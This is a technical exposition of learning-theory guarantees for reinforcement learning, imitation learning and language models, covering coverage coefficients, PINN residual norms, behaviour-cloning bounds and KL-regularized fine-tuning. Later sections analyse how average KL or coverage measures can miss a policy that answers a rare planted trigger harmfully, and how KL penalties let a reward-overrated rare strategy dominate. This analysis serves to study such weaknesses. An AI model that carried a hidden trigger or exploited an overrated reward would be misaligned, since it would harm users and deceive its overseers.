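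Whatever the program does, its next state is at most C times as likely as under P, so the change-of-measure argument limits the average error there. If P is spread evenly over a million states and some action leads to one of them for certain, C is one million. This multiplies the bound by 1,000 for p = 2 and by only 2 for p = 20, but establishing a small error in such a high norm takes far more data.

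C can be infinite whatever distribution P the developer samples from. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Scherrer, 2018) gives an example in which the start state offers infinitely many actions, and action number a always leads to state number a. A finite C would require P to give each of these states a probability of at least 1/C, but infinitely many such probabilities cannot add up to 1. Text of limited length has finitely many states, but C can still be very large. If the state is the text so far, each token always leads to one new state. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> texts of ten tokens, so C is at least about 10<sup>47</sup> for any P. Learning may still succeed in such cases, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

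### What the data have to cover

Munos's coefficient is large partly because it includes transitions that no sensible policy would make. Later work uses weaker requirements. Suppose the office assistant first chooses one of 1,000 tools, each of which leads to its own state, and only one tool is right. It chose the right tool in 90 per cent of the logged runs, and chose each of the other 999 equally often in the remaining 10 per cent.

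| Coefficient | States whose probability it compares with P | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Per transition | those that can follow any action in any state | 9,990 |
| All policies | those that any policy visits | 9,990 |
| Coverability | the same, but for the best possible choice of P | 1,000 |
| Single policy | those that the optimal policy visits | 1.1 |

The first two values agree because the assistant can reach every tool's state at will. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the per-transition coefficient is at least as large as the all-policy one and can be arbitrarily larger. For example, if a crash can follow only from a state that comes up once in 1,000 runs under any policy, the all-policy ratio for the crash is at most a thousandth of the per-transition ratio. Covering all policies can still require a lot of data. In Go, as Che points out, almost every position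 is reachable under some policy, so the data requirement grows with the number of positions.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets coverability as the best concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve, so it depends on the problem and not on a particular dataset. A coefficient can also compare whole trajectories, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that it can then be exponentially larger. The ratios for the individual actions multiply, as they do for the tokens of a request.

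The single-policy coefficient is the easiest to keep small. It is exactly 1 if P matches the optimal policy's own visits, though choosing such a P requires knowing roughly where a good policy goes. Whether a small single-policy coefficient is enough for a guarantee depends on the algorithm. In *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, Scherrer (2014) compares several algorithms and finds that standard policy iteration needs data covering every sequence of policies, while conservative policy iteration has a guarantee with the single-policy coefficient. Conservative policy iteration mixes a small share of the new greedy policy into the old one and collects fresh data from the mixture, so the visited states change slowly. But the number of iterations can grow as 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 iterations instead of about five, ignoring constants. Another algorithm achieves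 nearly the same guarantee in few iterations, again by storing its policies and running them in sequence.

### Small residuals and large errors in continuous time

In continuous time the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Suppose a controller pushes a state x with n coordinates at velocity m while noise of strength σ disturbs it. If u(x, t) is the lowest expected cost from time t to the end, then

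∂u/∂t + ½σ²Δu + min over m of ( cost rate + m·∇u ) = 0, with u(x, T) = g(x)

Here ∇u is the gradient of u, Δu is the sum of its second derivatives in the coordinates of x, and g(x) is the cost of ending at x. A physics-informed neural network learns u by minimizing the residual, the amount by which the network violates the equation. The usual loss is the mean squared residual, an L<sup>2</sup> measure, but the developer needs a small error in u itself.

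Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L<sup>2</sup> Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, asked when a small residual guarantees this. They studied cost rates that add up a power α<sub>i</sub> > 1 of each control coordinate, plus a term that depends only on the state and time. Carrying out the minimization gives

∂u/∂t + ½σ²Δu − Σ A<sub>i</sub>|∂u/∂x<sub>i</sub>|<sup>c<sub>i</sub></sup> = φ(x, t), with c<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub>/(α<sub>i</sub> − 1)

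Let c be the largest c<sub>i</sub>, and suppose c ≤ 2. They measure the equation's residual in L<sup>p</sup> and the error at the final time in L<sup>q</sup>. Once both are small enough, the error in u and its gradient over any bounded region is at most a constant times their sum, provided that

p ≥ max( 2, (1 − 1/c)n ) and q > (c − 1)n² / ( (2 − c)n + 2 )

The theorem measures the error in u and its gradient in L<sup>r</sup>, for any r with 1 ≤ r < r<sub>0</sub>, where r<sub>0</sub> = (n + 2)q/(n + q). It also requires 1/r<sub>0</sub> ≥ 1/p − 1/n. With quadratic control costs, c is 2, so in 100 dimensions p must be at least 50 and q more than 5,000. A second version of the theorem allows c above 2 and includes the gradient of the final-time error, which lowers the requirement on q to just over 96.

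The negative result shows that p must grow with n. For one equation in this class, and any p from 1 to n/4, there are smooth functions that match the final cost exactly and have an arbitrarily small L<sup>p</sup> residual, but are arbitrarily far from the true solution. In 100 dimensions this covers every p up to 25, including the usual p = 2. For quadratic costs in 100 dimensions, the two theorems leave open the case of p between 25 and 50.

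A small region of false reward shows how this can happen. Suppose a learned u has a residual of 1/r³ inside a ball of radius r and zero elsewhere. Then u is the exact solution of a different problem, in which the controller receives a reward of 1/r³ per unit of time while it is in the ball. Holding the state there against the noise incurs a control penalty on the order of 1/r² per unit of time. Once r is small enough, the reward outweighs the penalty, and the best action in this problem from anywhere nearby is to steer into the ball and stay. This makes u far too low over a wide area, and the error grows without limit as r shrinks. But the L<sup>p</sup> norm of the residual is proportional to r<sup>n/p − 3</sup>, which goes to zero if p is below n/3, because a small ball in many dimensions has almost no volume. In a control problem, an error in a tiny region can change the chosen action in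 any state from which the controller can reach that region, whereas the office assistant's errors on the set A affected only requests in A.

The theory suggests training with a large p, but minimizing such a loss directly failed. On a 100-dimensional problem with a known solution, the mean relative error was 2.42 per cent with an L<sup>4</sup> loss, 54 per cent with L<sup>8</sup> and 113 per cent with L<sup>16</sup>. When p is large, nearly all the loss comes from a few points that random sampling rarely includes. Wang and colleagues therefore used a search, as in adversarial training, to approximate the uniform residual. Each training step draws random points, moves them through 20 small gradient steps towards larger residuals, and then adjusts the network to reduce the residuals at the new points. The step treats the final-time condition the same way. When they applied the search only to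 the final-time condition, the error was still 2.79 per cent.

| Relative error | 100 dimensions, L<sup>2</sup> loss | 100 dimensions, search | 250 dimensions, L<sup>2</sup> loss | 250 dimensions, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L<sup>1</sup> | 3.47% | 0.27% | 6.74% | 0.95% |
| L<sup>2</sup> | 4.25% | 0.33% | 7.67% | 1.18% |
| L<sup>1</sup>, including the gradient | 11.31% | 2.22% | 17.51% | 4.38% |

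Three other methods that kept the L<sup>2</sup> loss had L<sup>1</sup> errors of at least 3.05 per cent in 100 dimensions and 6.72 per cent in 250.

The improvement is large, but it does not isolate the effect of the norm. Training points came from a Gaussian distribution, while test points came from the unit cube, where a 100-dimensional Gaussian point lands with a probability of about 10<sup>−47</sup>. The search can move each coordinate by up to 1, so it may have helped partly by changing where the network trained. It also needed about 20 extra gradient computations per training step. The L<sup>2</sup> baseline's errors were only a few per cent, while the theorem allows unlimited errors, so ordinary training did not produce the worst functions the theorem allows. The search method's uniform loss was still 0.71 at the end of training in 100 dimensions, so its good average results do not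 show that the residual is small everywhere.

### Policies trained by deep reinforcement learning

The classical bound applies to neural networks as well as to simpler approximators, because its proof uses only the size of the errors. But using it requires a bound on the error in every state, which samples alone rarely provide. The average-error bounds need a coverage coefficient instead. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can compute the single-policy coefficient exactly from data, because it depends on the unknown optimal policy. Newer theorems seldom avoid the coverage coefficient. For example, the bounds in *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) still grow polynomially with it.

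Even the average Bellman error (the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation) is hard to measure from logged data. Suppose a state gives no reward now and leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or one worth 100. With γ = 0.99, its correct value is 49.5, but each observed transition gives an estimate of 0 or 99. A perfect value function therefore appears to be wrong by 49.5 every time. Separating this noise from real error generally requires a second independent outcome from the same state, which a simulator can provide but logged data usually can't. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2021) describes this as a reason why learning theory has needed strong assumptions about the class of functions.

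Realizability, the assumption that the class contains the target, becomes more plausible as networks get larger. Many proofs also need Bellman completeness, meaning that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Che explains that adding functions to the class preserves realizability but can break completeness, because the updates of the new functions may fall outside the class. Good coverage does not always make up for a lack of completeness. For the linear case, Che reports that even when the data cover all policies and the class contains every policy's value function, no algorithm can solve all such problems from a reasonable number of separate transitions. A reasonable amount of data is enough if it consists of complete trajectories.

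Xie and Jiang's algorithm assumes only realizability of the function class, but it also requires the strict per-transition coverage of the data and compares every pair of functions in the class. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸), where ε is the loss as a share of the largest possible value. For γ = 0.99 and a loss of 10 per cent, that factor alone is 10<sup>20</sup>.

The theory of offline learning is simpler when a table can hold every state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a finite single-policy coefficient is then both necessary and sufficient, and that the number of samples required is proportional to it. Deep reinforcement learning rarely deals with so few states, but coverage probably matters there too, since a log that contains no good behaviour in some situation gives little basis for learning it.

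Agents that collect new data during training are better able to correct overestimated action values, because they try those actions and observe the results. Small policy updates also help by keeping the agent near states it has recently visited, although developers usually choose the step size by experiment rather than by the rule in the proof for conservative policy iteration. Agents correct these overestimates only in states that come up in training. For example, KataGo's self-play did not remove its weakness to ring attacks. The opponent is part of a player's environment, so a new opponent changes which states follow each move, and good coverage of games against the old opponent no longer bounds the loss.

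## Average distances between whole sequences

A policy can also learn by imitation, without a value function. Language models start this way, by learning to predict the next token of human-written text, and many robots learn from recordings of a skilled operator. A guarantee for such a policy has to bound how much the whole texts or trajectories it produces differ from those of the target.

### Three distances

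Let p\*(y) be the probability that the target policy f\* produces the whole sequence y, and p̂(y) the probability that the learned policy f̂ produces it. Each sequence includes its prompt, and prompts come from the same distribution for both policies. Three common distances are

- total variation: TV = ½ Σ |p\*(y) − p̂(y)|
- squared Hellinger distance: H² = Σ (√p\*(y) − √p̂(y))²
- KL divergence: KL(f\*‖f̂) = Σ p\*(y) log( p\*(y)/p̂(y) )

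Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same event. H² lies between 0 and 2, although some authors halve it. KL has no upper limit and is infinite if f\* can produce a sequence that f̂ never produces. The distances satisfy H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H and H² ≤ KL, so the other two are small whenever KL is small, but KL can be infinite even when they are tiny.

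For example, the office assistant that carries out every request in the one-in-a-million set A has a total variation of 0.000001 from the target and an H² of 0.000002, but its KL is infinite because it never gives the correct refusal. If it refused 1 per cent of the requests in A, the KL would be only 0.000001 × log 100, or about 0.0000046.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use the Hellinger distance to limit the loss of quality. If a score between 0 and 1 rates each whole text, the learned policy's expected score is at most H below the target's. For behaviour that the target never shows, the limit is tighter. Sorting texts into "harmful" and "other" cannot increase the Hellinger distance, so if harmful texts have probability q\* under the target and q under the learned policy,

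(√q − √q\*)² ≤ H²

With H = 0.01 and q\* = 0, q is at most 0.0001. At a billion requests a day, that still allows 100,000 harmful texts a day.

### The chain rule

The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of a ratio of two such probabilities is a sum. Let c<sub>t</sub> be the prompt and all the tokens before token t. Then

log( p\*(y)/p̂(y) ) = Σ<sub>t</sub> log( p\*(y<sub>t</sub> | c<sub>t</sub>) / p̂(y<sub>t</sub> | c<sub>t</sub>) )

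Averaging both sides over texts from f\* gives the chain rule:

KL(f\*‖f̂) = Σ<sub>t</sub> E<sub>f\*</sub>[ KL between the two policies' next-token probabilities after c<sub>t</sub> ]

The sequence KL is the expected sum of the per-token KLs. The expectation is over contexts sampled from the target, so contexts that only the learned policy would generate have no weight.

Next-token training minimizes the cross-entropy, the average of log(1/p̂(y)) over texts y from f\*. The cross-entropy equals the KL plus the entropy of f\*. Since that entropy doesn't depend on the learned policy, lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL by the same amount.

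Small per-token differences can add up to a noticeable difference between texts. Suppose the target generates 1,000 binary digits by tossing a fair coin, and the learned policy generates a 1 with probability 0.522. The KL is about 0.001 per digit and about 1 for the whole sequence. The expected number of ones is 522 instead of 500, a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, and the total variation is about 0.5. Someone given one sequence from either policy could guess its source correctly about three times in four.

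### Behaviour cloning and the length of the task

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations, and next-token prediction is a special case. For a long time, its standard guarantee was a bound published by Ross and Bagnell in 2010, which grows with the square of the horizon T, the number of steps in the task.

Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learned action is wrong, averaged over the T steps, in states that the expert visits. The chance of at least one mistake in an episode is at most Tε. After the first mistake the policy may reach states that the expert never visited, where nothing limits its errors, and it can lose up to T in reward. The expected loss is therefore at most

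Tε × T = T²ε

With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 100 out of a possible 1,000. A car that leaves the road at the first step in a tenth of its trips and never gets back on, but drives perfectly in the rest, loses exactly this much.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the second factor of T is often unnecessary. The simplest case has a finite class Π of deterministic policies, one of which is the expert. Let ρ be the share of whole trajectories on which some other policy makes at least one mistake. That policy matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)<sup>n</sup>, as in the 3/n rule. The chance that any policy this bad matches them all is at most |Π|(1 − ρ)<sup>n</sup> ≤ |Π|e<sup>−ρn</sup>. Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

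ρ ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n

for every policy that fits the demonstrations perfectly. T does not appear. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, ρ is at most 0.0017, so the expected loss over 1,000 steps is at most 1.7. The older argument starts from the same number as a limit on the per-step error and multiplies it by T², giving a useless bound of 1,700.

Counting whole trajectories also removes the problem of unfamiliar states. Until their first disagreement, the learned policy and the expert are in the same state. The probability that a trajectory contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so it can be estimated from the expert's demonstrations.

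For policies that choose actions at random, Foster and colleagues replace ρ with the Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions. Choosing the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability, which is next-token training for text, ensures with probability at least 1 − δ that

H² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

If the expert is deterministic and the total reward never exceeds R, the loss is at most 4R × H². This comes to about 13 in the example, which is looser than 1.7, but imperfect training weakens this bound much less. If the training algorithm stops slightly short of the best fit, the loss from per-step counting can grow by a factor of T, while the bound for the logarithmic loss has no such factor.

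### What the bound assumes

The expert must belong to Π, and the policies must use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. If each step has a separate policy, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, which restores the missing factor.

The size of log|Π| matters even with shared parameters. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup> possible settings, so log|Π| is about 11 billion. By this crude count, guaranteeing H² ≤ 0.01 would take about two trillion demonstrations. Finer counts can reduce this number because many settings compute nearly the same function, but the formula alone does not certify a large language model.

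Experts who act randomly are also harder to imitate, because the guaranteed loss falls only as R√(log|Π|/n). If R = T, some problems require a number of demonstrations proportional to T². A number proportional to T is enough if no single action changes the expected future reward by more than a constant. For a language model that receives one score between 0 and 1 for a whole text, R is 1, so the text's length does not matter.

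The quadratic bound had encouraged interactive methods such as DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches. Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method can improve on their bound for every policy class with shared parameters, even when mistakes are easy to correct. Interaction can still help greatly in particular problems. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern and its second action is a simple correction. An interactive learner can ignore the pattern and learn the correction from a few episodes, but a learner that has only recordings of the expert must imitate both.

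They tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks of the same architecture, so the class was certain to contain the expert. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. The loss hardly changed for the walker and fell slightly in Beamrider. Longer episodes contain more examples, which may explain the improvement.

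In a third task, a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets correctly, and its loss increased with the sequence's length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert having to be more complex for longer sequences, citing as evidence that the size of the expert's weights grew with length. This is plausible, but their theory can account for both flat and rising loss curves, so either result supports it only modestly.

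On the walking task, some policies trained with squared error had nearly the same validation error but very different rewards. The estimated Hellinger distance between trajectories still predicted the reward well.

### When the class does not contain the target

Without realizability, minimizing the logarithmic loss can select a much worse policy than the best one in the class. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model with one parameter θ between 0 and 1 generates T binary digits. The target's digits are fair coin tosses after a common prompt and all ones after a rare prompt, which has probability 1/T. The model generates a 1 with probability s(θ/√T) after the common prompt and s(θ) after the rare one, where s(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>).

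Let T be 10,000. With θ = 0, the model is exactly right after the common prompt, and its H² is at most 0.0002. Raising θ to 1 reduces the loss after the rare prompt by 0.38 per digit. The rare prompt has probability 1/10,000 and is followed by 10,000 digits, so this lowers the average loss per sequence by 0.38. After the common prompt, the probability of a 1 rises only from 0.5 to 0.5025, which adds about 0.125 to the loss of a whole sequence. Training therefore leads to θ = 1, even with unlimited data, and H² rises to about 0.06, roughly 300 times its smallest value.

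A prompt of probability p can add at most 2p to H², but it can add an amount proportional to pT to the logarithmic loss. So a rare prompt with long, badly predicted answers can still influence training enough to distort the policy's behaviour on common prompts.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any training objective that sums losses over tokens can produce a model whose H² exceeds the best possible value by a factor proportional to T. Comparing whole models in pairs reduces this factor to a constant but is computationally impractical. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm with a factor of at most order √T for a simple class of models with binary tokens. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the class can achieve a smaller order in general.

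Other imperfections in the data also increase the amount needed. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) constructs a hard case in which the expert usually gives an answer that no student policy can give. Only one in C demonstrations is useful, so the number required grows in proportion to C. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), randomly corrupted expert feedback can make the amount of data needed grow in proportion to T, even for an interactive learner.

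### Continuous actions

Matching an expert exactly makes sense for tokens but not for steering angles. If a deterministic expert turns the wheel by 0.300 radians and a deterministic learned policy turns it by 0.301, H² takes its maximum value of 2 because the actions differ. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this is unavoidable. Given n exact samples of a function with slope at most 1, a learner can estimate the function to within an average error of about 1/n, but it has zero chance of matching it exactly at a new input. The bound of Foster and colleagues is then valid but useless, so the developer has to rely on the average error in the actions.

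That error can grow exponentially during execution. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of control problems in which the expert is smooth and the effects of any disturbance die out quickly, with or without the expert in control. Yet for any method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, the family contains a problem on which the execution error after T steps is at least a constant times 1.05<sup>T</sup> times the achievable error on the expert's own states, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05<sup>T</sup> is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

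The proof uses two possible physical systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilizes its own system but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert. A policy that imitates the experts pushes one of the systems further off course at every step.

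Knowing the dynamics removes this difficulty in principle, as do demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. More complex policies can also avoid this particular problem. But if the system may be unstable, no method that uses only the expert's ordinary trajectories can avoid exponential growth in every case.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that two common practices in robotics prevent it. In action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. If the system is stable by itself, deviations shrink during each chunk, before the policy can react to them wrongly. The other practice adds random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the recordings show the expert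 recovering from small deviations. This also works for some systems that are unstable by themselves, provided the expert stabilizes them.

Foster and colleagues' walking figure also has continuous actions, and its loss did not grow with the horizon. This suggests that exponential growth is not typical of every robotics task, though it doesn't contradict a worst-case theorem.

### The coverage profile

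For text, sequence KL has a different weakness: it is an average, and a few extreme values can dominate it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that shows how the error is distributed. The coverage profile is

Cov<sub>N</sub> = probability, for y drawn from f\*, that p\*(y)/p̂(y) ≥ N

where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt. It is the share of the target's answers that the learned model makes at least N times too unlikely, so a lower value is better. KL is the mean of log(p\*(y)/p̂(y)), and the coverage profile gives the probability that this same quantity is at least log N. The two are related by

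Cov<sub>N</sub> ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N)

For KL = 1 and N = 1,000, the bound is 17 per cent. For KL = 10 it exceeds 100 per cent and gives no information, although the coverage may still be good.

Coverage determines how well Best-of-N sampling can work. In this method, a model draws N answers and a checker keeps the best one. Suppose each prompt has one right answer, which the target always gives. Model A always gives it for 99 per cent of prompts, but gives it with probability e<sup>−1000</sup> for the rest. Model B gives it with probability e<sup>−9</sup>, or about 1 in 8,100, for every prompt.

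| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the target | 10 | 9 |
| Cov<sub>100</sub> | 1% | 100% |
| Success rate with 100 answers per prompt | 99% | 1.2% |

Model B has the lower KL but is almost useless. Chen and colleagues use Cov to prove upper and lower bounds on how far Best-of-N falls short of the target. If Cov<sub>M</sub> is at most 1/2, drawing 2M log(1/ε) answers brings the success rate to within Cov<sub>M</sub> + ε of the target's. Conversely, for any N there is a task on which Best-of-N's success rate is below the target's by at least half of Cov<sub>2N</sub>.

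In one experiment, small transformers learned to find paths through networks of numbered points. One rule for choosing among the valid paths applied to 90 per cent of the problems, and the opposite rule applied to the other 10 per cent. The models could not learn to tell the two kinds of problem apart. KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved and then got worse.

A simplified version explains this result. Suppose that on every problem the model gives probability a to the common rule's answer and 1 − a to the rare rule's answer. With a = 0.5, the KL is 0.69 and the model gives every right answer half its true probability. Training lowers the KL to 0.33 by raising a to 0.9, but the right answer on the rare problems then gets only a tenth of its true probability, so Cov<sub>8</sub> rises from 0 to 10 per cent. With eight answers per problem, the failure rate rises from 0.4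 to 4.3 per cent.

In a second experiment, KL grew roughly in proportion to the length of the path, while coverage hardly changed. About 6 per cent of the problems were too hard for the model to learn, and these accounted for most of the KL. The experiments are small, and Chen and colleagues designed them to separate the two measures, so the results do not show how often cross-entropy misleads developers of large models.

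Good coverage can also be easier to learn than a small KL. If an answer has probability one in a million and never appears in the training sample, maximum likelihood may give it probability zero. The KL is then infinite, but in the coverage profile this loses at most one in a million of the target's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that when the model class contains the target, maximum likelihood can achieve good coverage without the explicit dependence on sequence length that affects KL.

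Developers usually can't calculate either measure directly because they don't know the probabilities p\*(y), except in distillation, where the target is another model. To choose among saved versions of a model, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing them in pairs by counting how often one version gives a held-out answer at least N times the probability that the other does. The developer then selects the version whose worst result across these comparisons is best. In their first experiment, this method selected better versions than choosing the lowest KL did.

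The coverage profile has a serious limitation for safety, however. It averages over answers from the target, so it detects when the learned model makes good answers too unlikely, but not when it adds bad ones. An answer that the target never gives has zero weight, no matter how often the learned model gives it.

### One harmful answer in a million

Suppose a learned policy imitates the target perfectly except that, with probability δ = 0.000001, it gives a harmful answer that the target would never give:

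p̂(y) = (1 − δ)p\*(y) + δb(y)

where b is the distribution of harmful answers. Every answer that the target can give is now less likely by a factor of 1 − δ. The log ratio is the same for all of them, so

KL(f\*‖f̂) = −log(1 − δ) ≈ δ

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.000001 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | about 0.000001 |
| KL from target to learned policy | about 0.000001 |
| Cov<sub>2</sub> | 0 |
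| KL from learned policy to target | infinite |
| Expected harmful answers in a billion | 1,000 |

The KL doesn't depend on which answers the learned policy has added, so it would be about the same if b consisted of harmless typing errors. It is also far too small to notice in a validation loss, at one billionth per token in texts of 1,000 tokens. By the 3/n rule, a tester who samples answers directly would need about three million of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one.

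Swapping the policies in the KL makes it infinite here, but only because the target gives harmful answers a probability of exactly zero. If the target gave them a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup>, distributed in the same way as b, the reversed KL would be about

0.000001 × log(10<sup>9</sup>) − 0.000001 ≈ 0.00002

This distance is still tiny, even though harmful answers have become a billion times more likely. A ratio bound would rule out that increase unless its factor were at least a billion.

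### Rare prompts

The harmful answers in this example are spread evenly over all prompts. They could also be concentrated on a single prompt, and an average over prompts then says little about what happens there. Let prompt x have probability p(x), and let KL<sub>x</sub> be the KL between the two policies' answers to it. By the chain rule, the average KL is

ε = Σ p(x) × KL<sub>x</sub>

No term is negative, so each one is at most ε. For a prompt of probability p, this gives

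KL<sub>x</sub> ≤ ε/p

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), translates this into a limit on total variation. For an average KL of 0.001, the limits are:

| Probability of the prompt | Limit on KL for that prompt | Limit on total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 (no information) |

The limit on KL is reached if all the error falls on one prompt. Suppose a policy is perfect except on a prompt that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data. The target always gives that prompt the same right answer, which the learned policy gives with probability 1/e, or 37 per cent. The average KL is only 0.001, but the policy answers that prompt wrongly 63 per cent of the time.

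A planted trigger can be much rarer. If a prompt has probability one in a million, and the policy answers it harmfully 99 per cent of the time and correctly the other 1 per cent, the average KL is only about 0.0000046. The loss of the right answer adds only one in a million to Cov<sub>100</sub>. Anyone who knows the trigger can choose to send it, so its low probability in the training data offers no protection.

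Ordinary prompts can be rarer still. If each token has a probability of 1 in 20, a 20-token prompt has a probability of about 10<sup>−26</sup>. An average KL of 0.001 then implies only that the KL on that prompt is at most about 10<sup>23</sup>. A policy may still answer such prompts well because it generalizes from similar ones, but the average KL does not guarantee it.

The same calculation applies partway through an answer. If the target produces a given opening with probability p, averaged over prompts, the average KL between the two policies' continuations of that opening is at most ε/p. Some systems let the user write the first words of the model's answer. If the target would never write those words, p is zero and the sequence KL does not limit what the learned policy writes next.

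## Bounds on every event and policies optimised near a trusted one

After training a policy to imitate, developers usually train it for reward, which can produce behaviour that scores well but nobody wanted. A common safeguard is to keep the new policy close to one they trust. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, describes the usual method for learning from human feedback, which maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. The protection depends on the measure of closeness and the reference model.

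### Ratio bounds and KL limits

Let τ(y) be the probability that a trusted policy produces the whole sequence y, and π(y) the probability that the new policy produces it. A ratio bound with parameter k says

π(y) ≤ e<sup>k</sup>τ(y) for every y

Summing this bound over the sequences in an event B gives π(B) ≤ e<sup>k</sup>τ(B), so no event is more than e<sup>k</sup> times as likely under π as under the trusted policy τ. The bound is the sequence counterpart of uniform error because it limits log(π(y)/τ(y)) at every sequence, however unlikely.

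The KL from the new policy to the trusted one averages the same log ratio over the new policy's own sequences. A ratio bound therefore keeps this KL at or below k, but a KL of k does not imply a ratio bound. To see what it does imply, let B have probability p under the trusted policy and q under the new one. Sorting sequences into "B" and "not B" cannot increase the KL, so

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ k

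The terms q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) are never below −log 2, and −(1 − q) log(1 − p) is never negative. Therefore

q ≤ (k + log 2) / log(1/p)

For an event of probability one in a billion and k = 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), this is 10.69/20.72, or about one half. The ratio bound allows 22,026 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, or about 0.00002. Solving the first inequality exactly gives these limits:

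| Probability under the trusted policy | Limit from a ratio bound with k = 10 | Limit from a KL of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.022 | 0.76 |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0.000022 | 0.52 |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0.39 |
| 10<sup>−100</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>−96</sup> | 0.044 |

A policy can reach the KL limit by choosing B with the stated probability and otherwise keeping the trusted policy's proportions. Making a one-in-a-billion event certain requires a KL divergence of only log(10<sup>9</sup>), or 20.7 nats. A finite KL limit rules out only events that have zero probability under the trusted policy.

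A KL penalty can give a stronger guarantee than a KL limit. If the method subtracts λ times the KL from a reward r, the best policy has π(y) proportional to τ(y)e<sup>r(y)/λ</sup>. When r lies between 0 and 1, no sequence's probability increases by more than a factor of e<sup>1/λ</sup>, so the exact optimum satisfies a ratio bound with k = 1/λ. This gives k = 10 for λ = 0.1, but k = 100 for λ = 0.01, which is too large to be useful. The argument also covers only the exact optimum, which training may not find.

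Swapping the policies in the KL penalty makes it much weaker against rare mistakes. Suppose a bad strategy has probability one in a billion under the trusted policy τ, and the reward function overrates it by 2λ compared with everything else. Penalizing KL(π‖τ) raises its probability to about seven in a billion, while penalizing KL(τ‖π) raises it to one half. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under the KL(τ‖π) penalty, if one strategy's reward exceeds all others by at least λ/ε, its probability is at least 1 − ε, however rare it was under τ. In a three-action example from *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a rare, poor action that the learner overvalues gets a probability of 0.072 with KL(π‖τ) and 0.519 with KL(τ‖π).

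### How errors in the logits add up

A small uniform error in a network's scores implies a bound on probability ratios. A language model computes a logit z<sub>a</sub> for every token a and gives that token the probability e<sup>z<sub>a</sub></sup>/Σ<sub>b</sub>e<sup>z<sub>b</sub></sup>. Suppose every logit is within 0.01 of the trusted policy's in every context. The numerator can be at most e<sup>0.01</sup> times too large and the denominator at most e<sup>0.01</sup> times too small, so no token is more than e<sup>0.02</sup> times as likely as under the trusted policy. Over 1,000 tokens, this factor can grow to e<sup>20</sup>, about 485 million. By this bound alone, an event with a one-in-a-billion probability under the trusted policy could reach a probability of 0.49.

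Only texts that were already extremely unlikely can become more likely by anything close to that factor. Suppose the trusted policy generates 1,000 independent binary digits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.5, and the logit errors raise that probability to 0.505. A text of 1,000 ones becomes about 21,000 times more likely, but its original probability was about 10<sup>−301</sup>. The chance of at least 595 ones rises only from about one in a billion to about seven in a billion.

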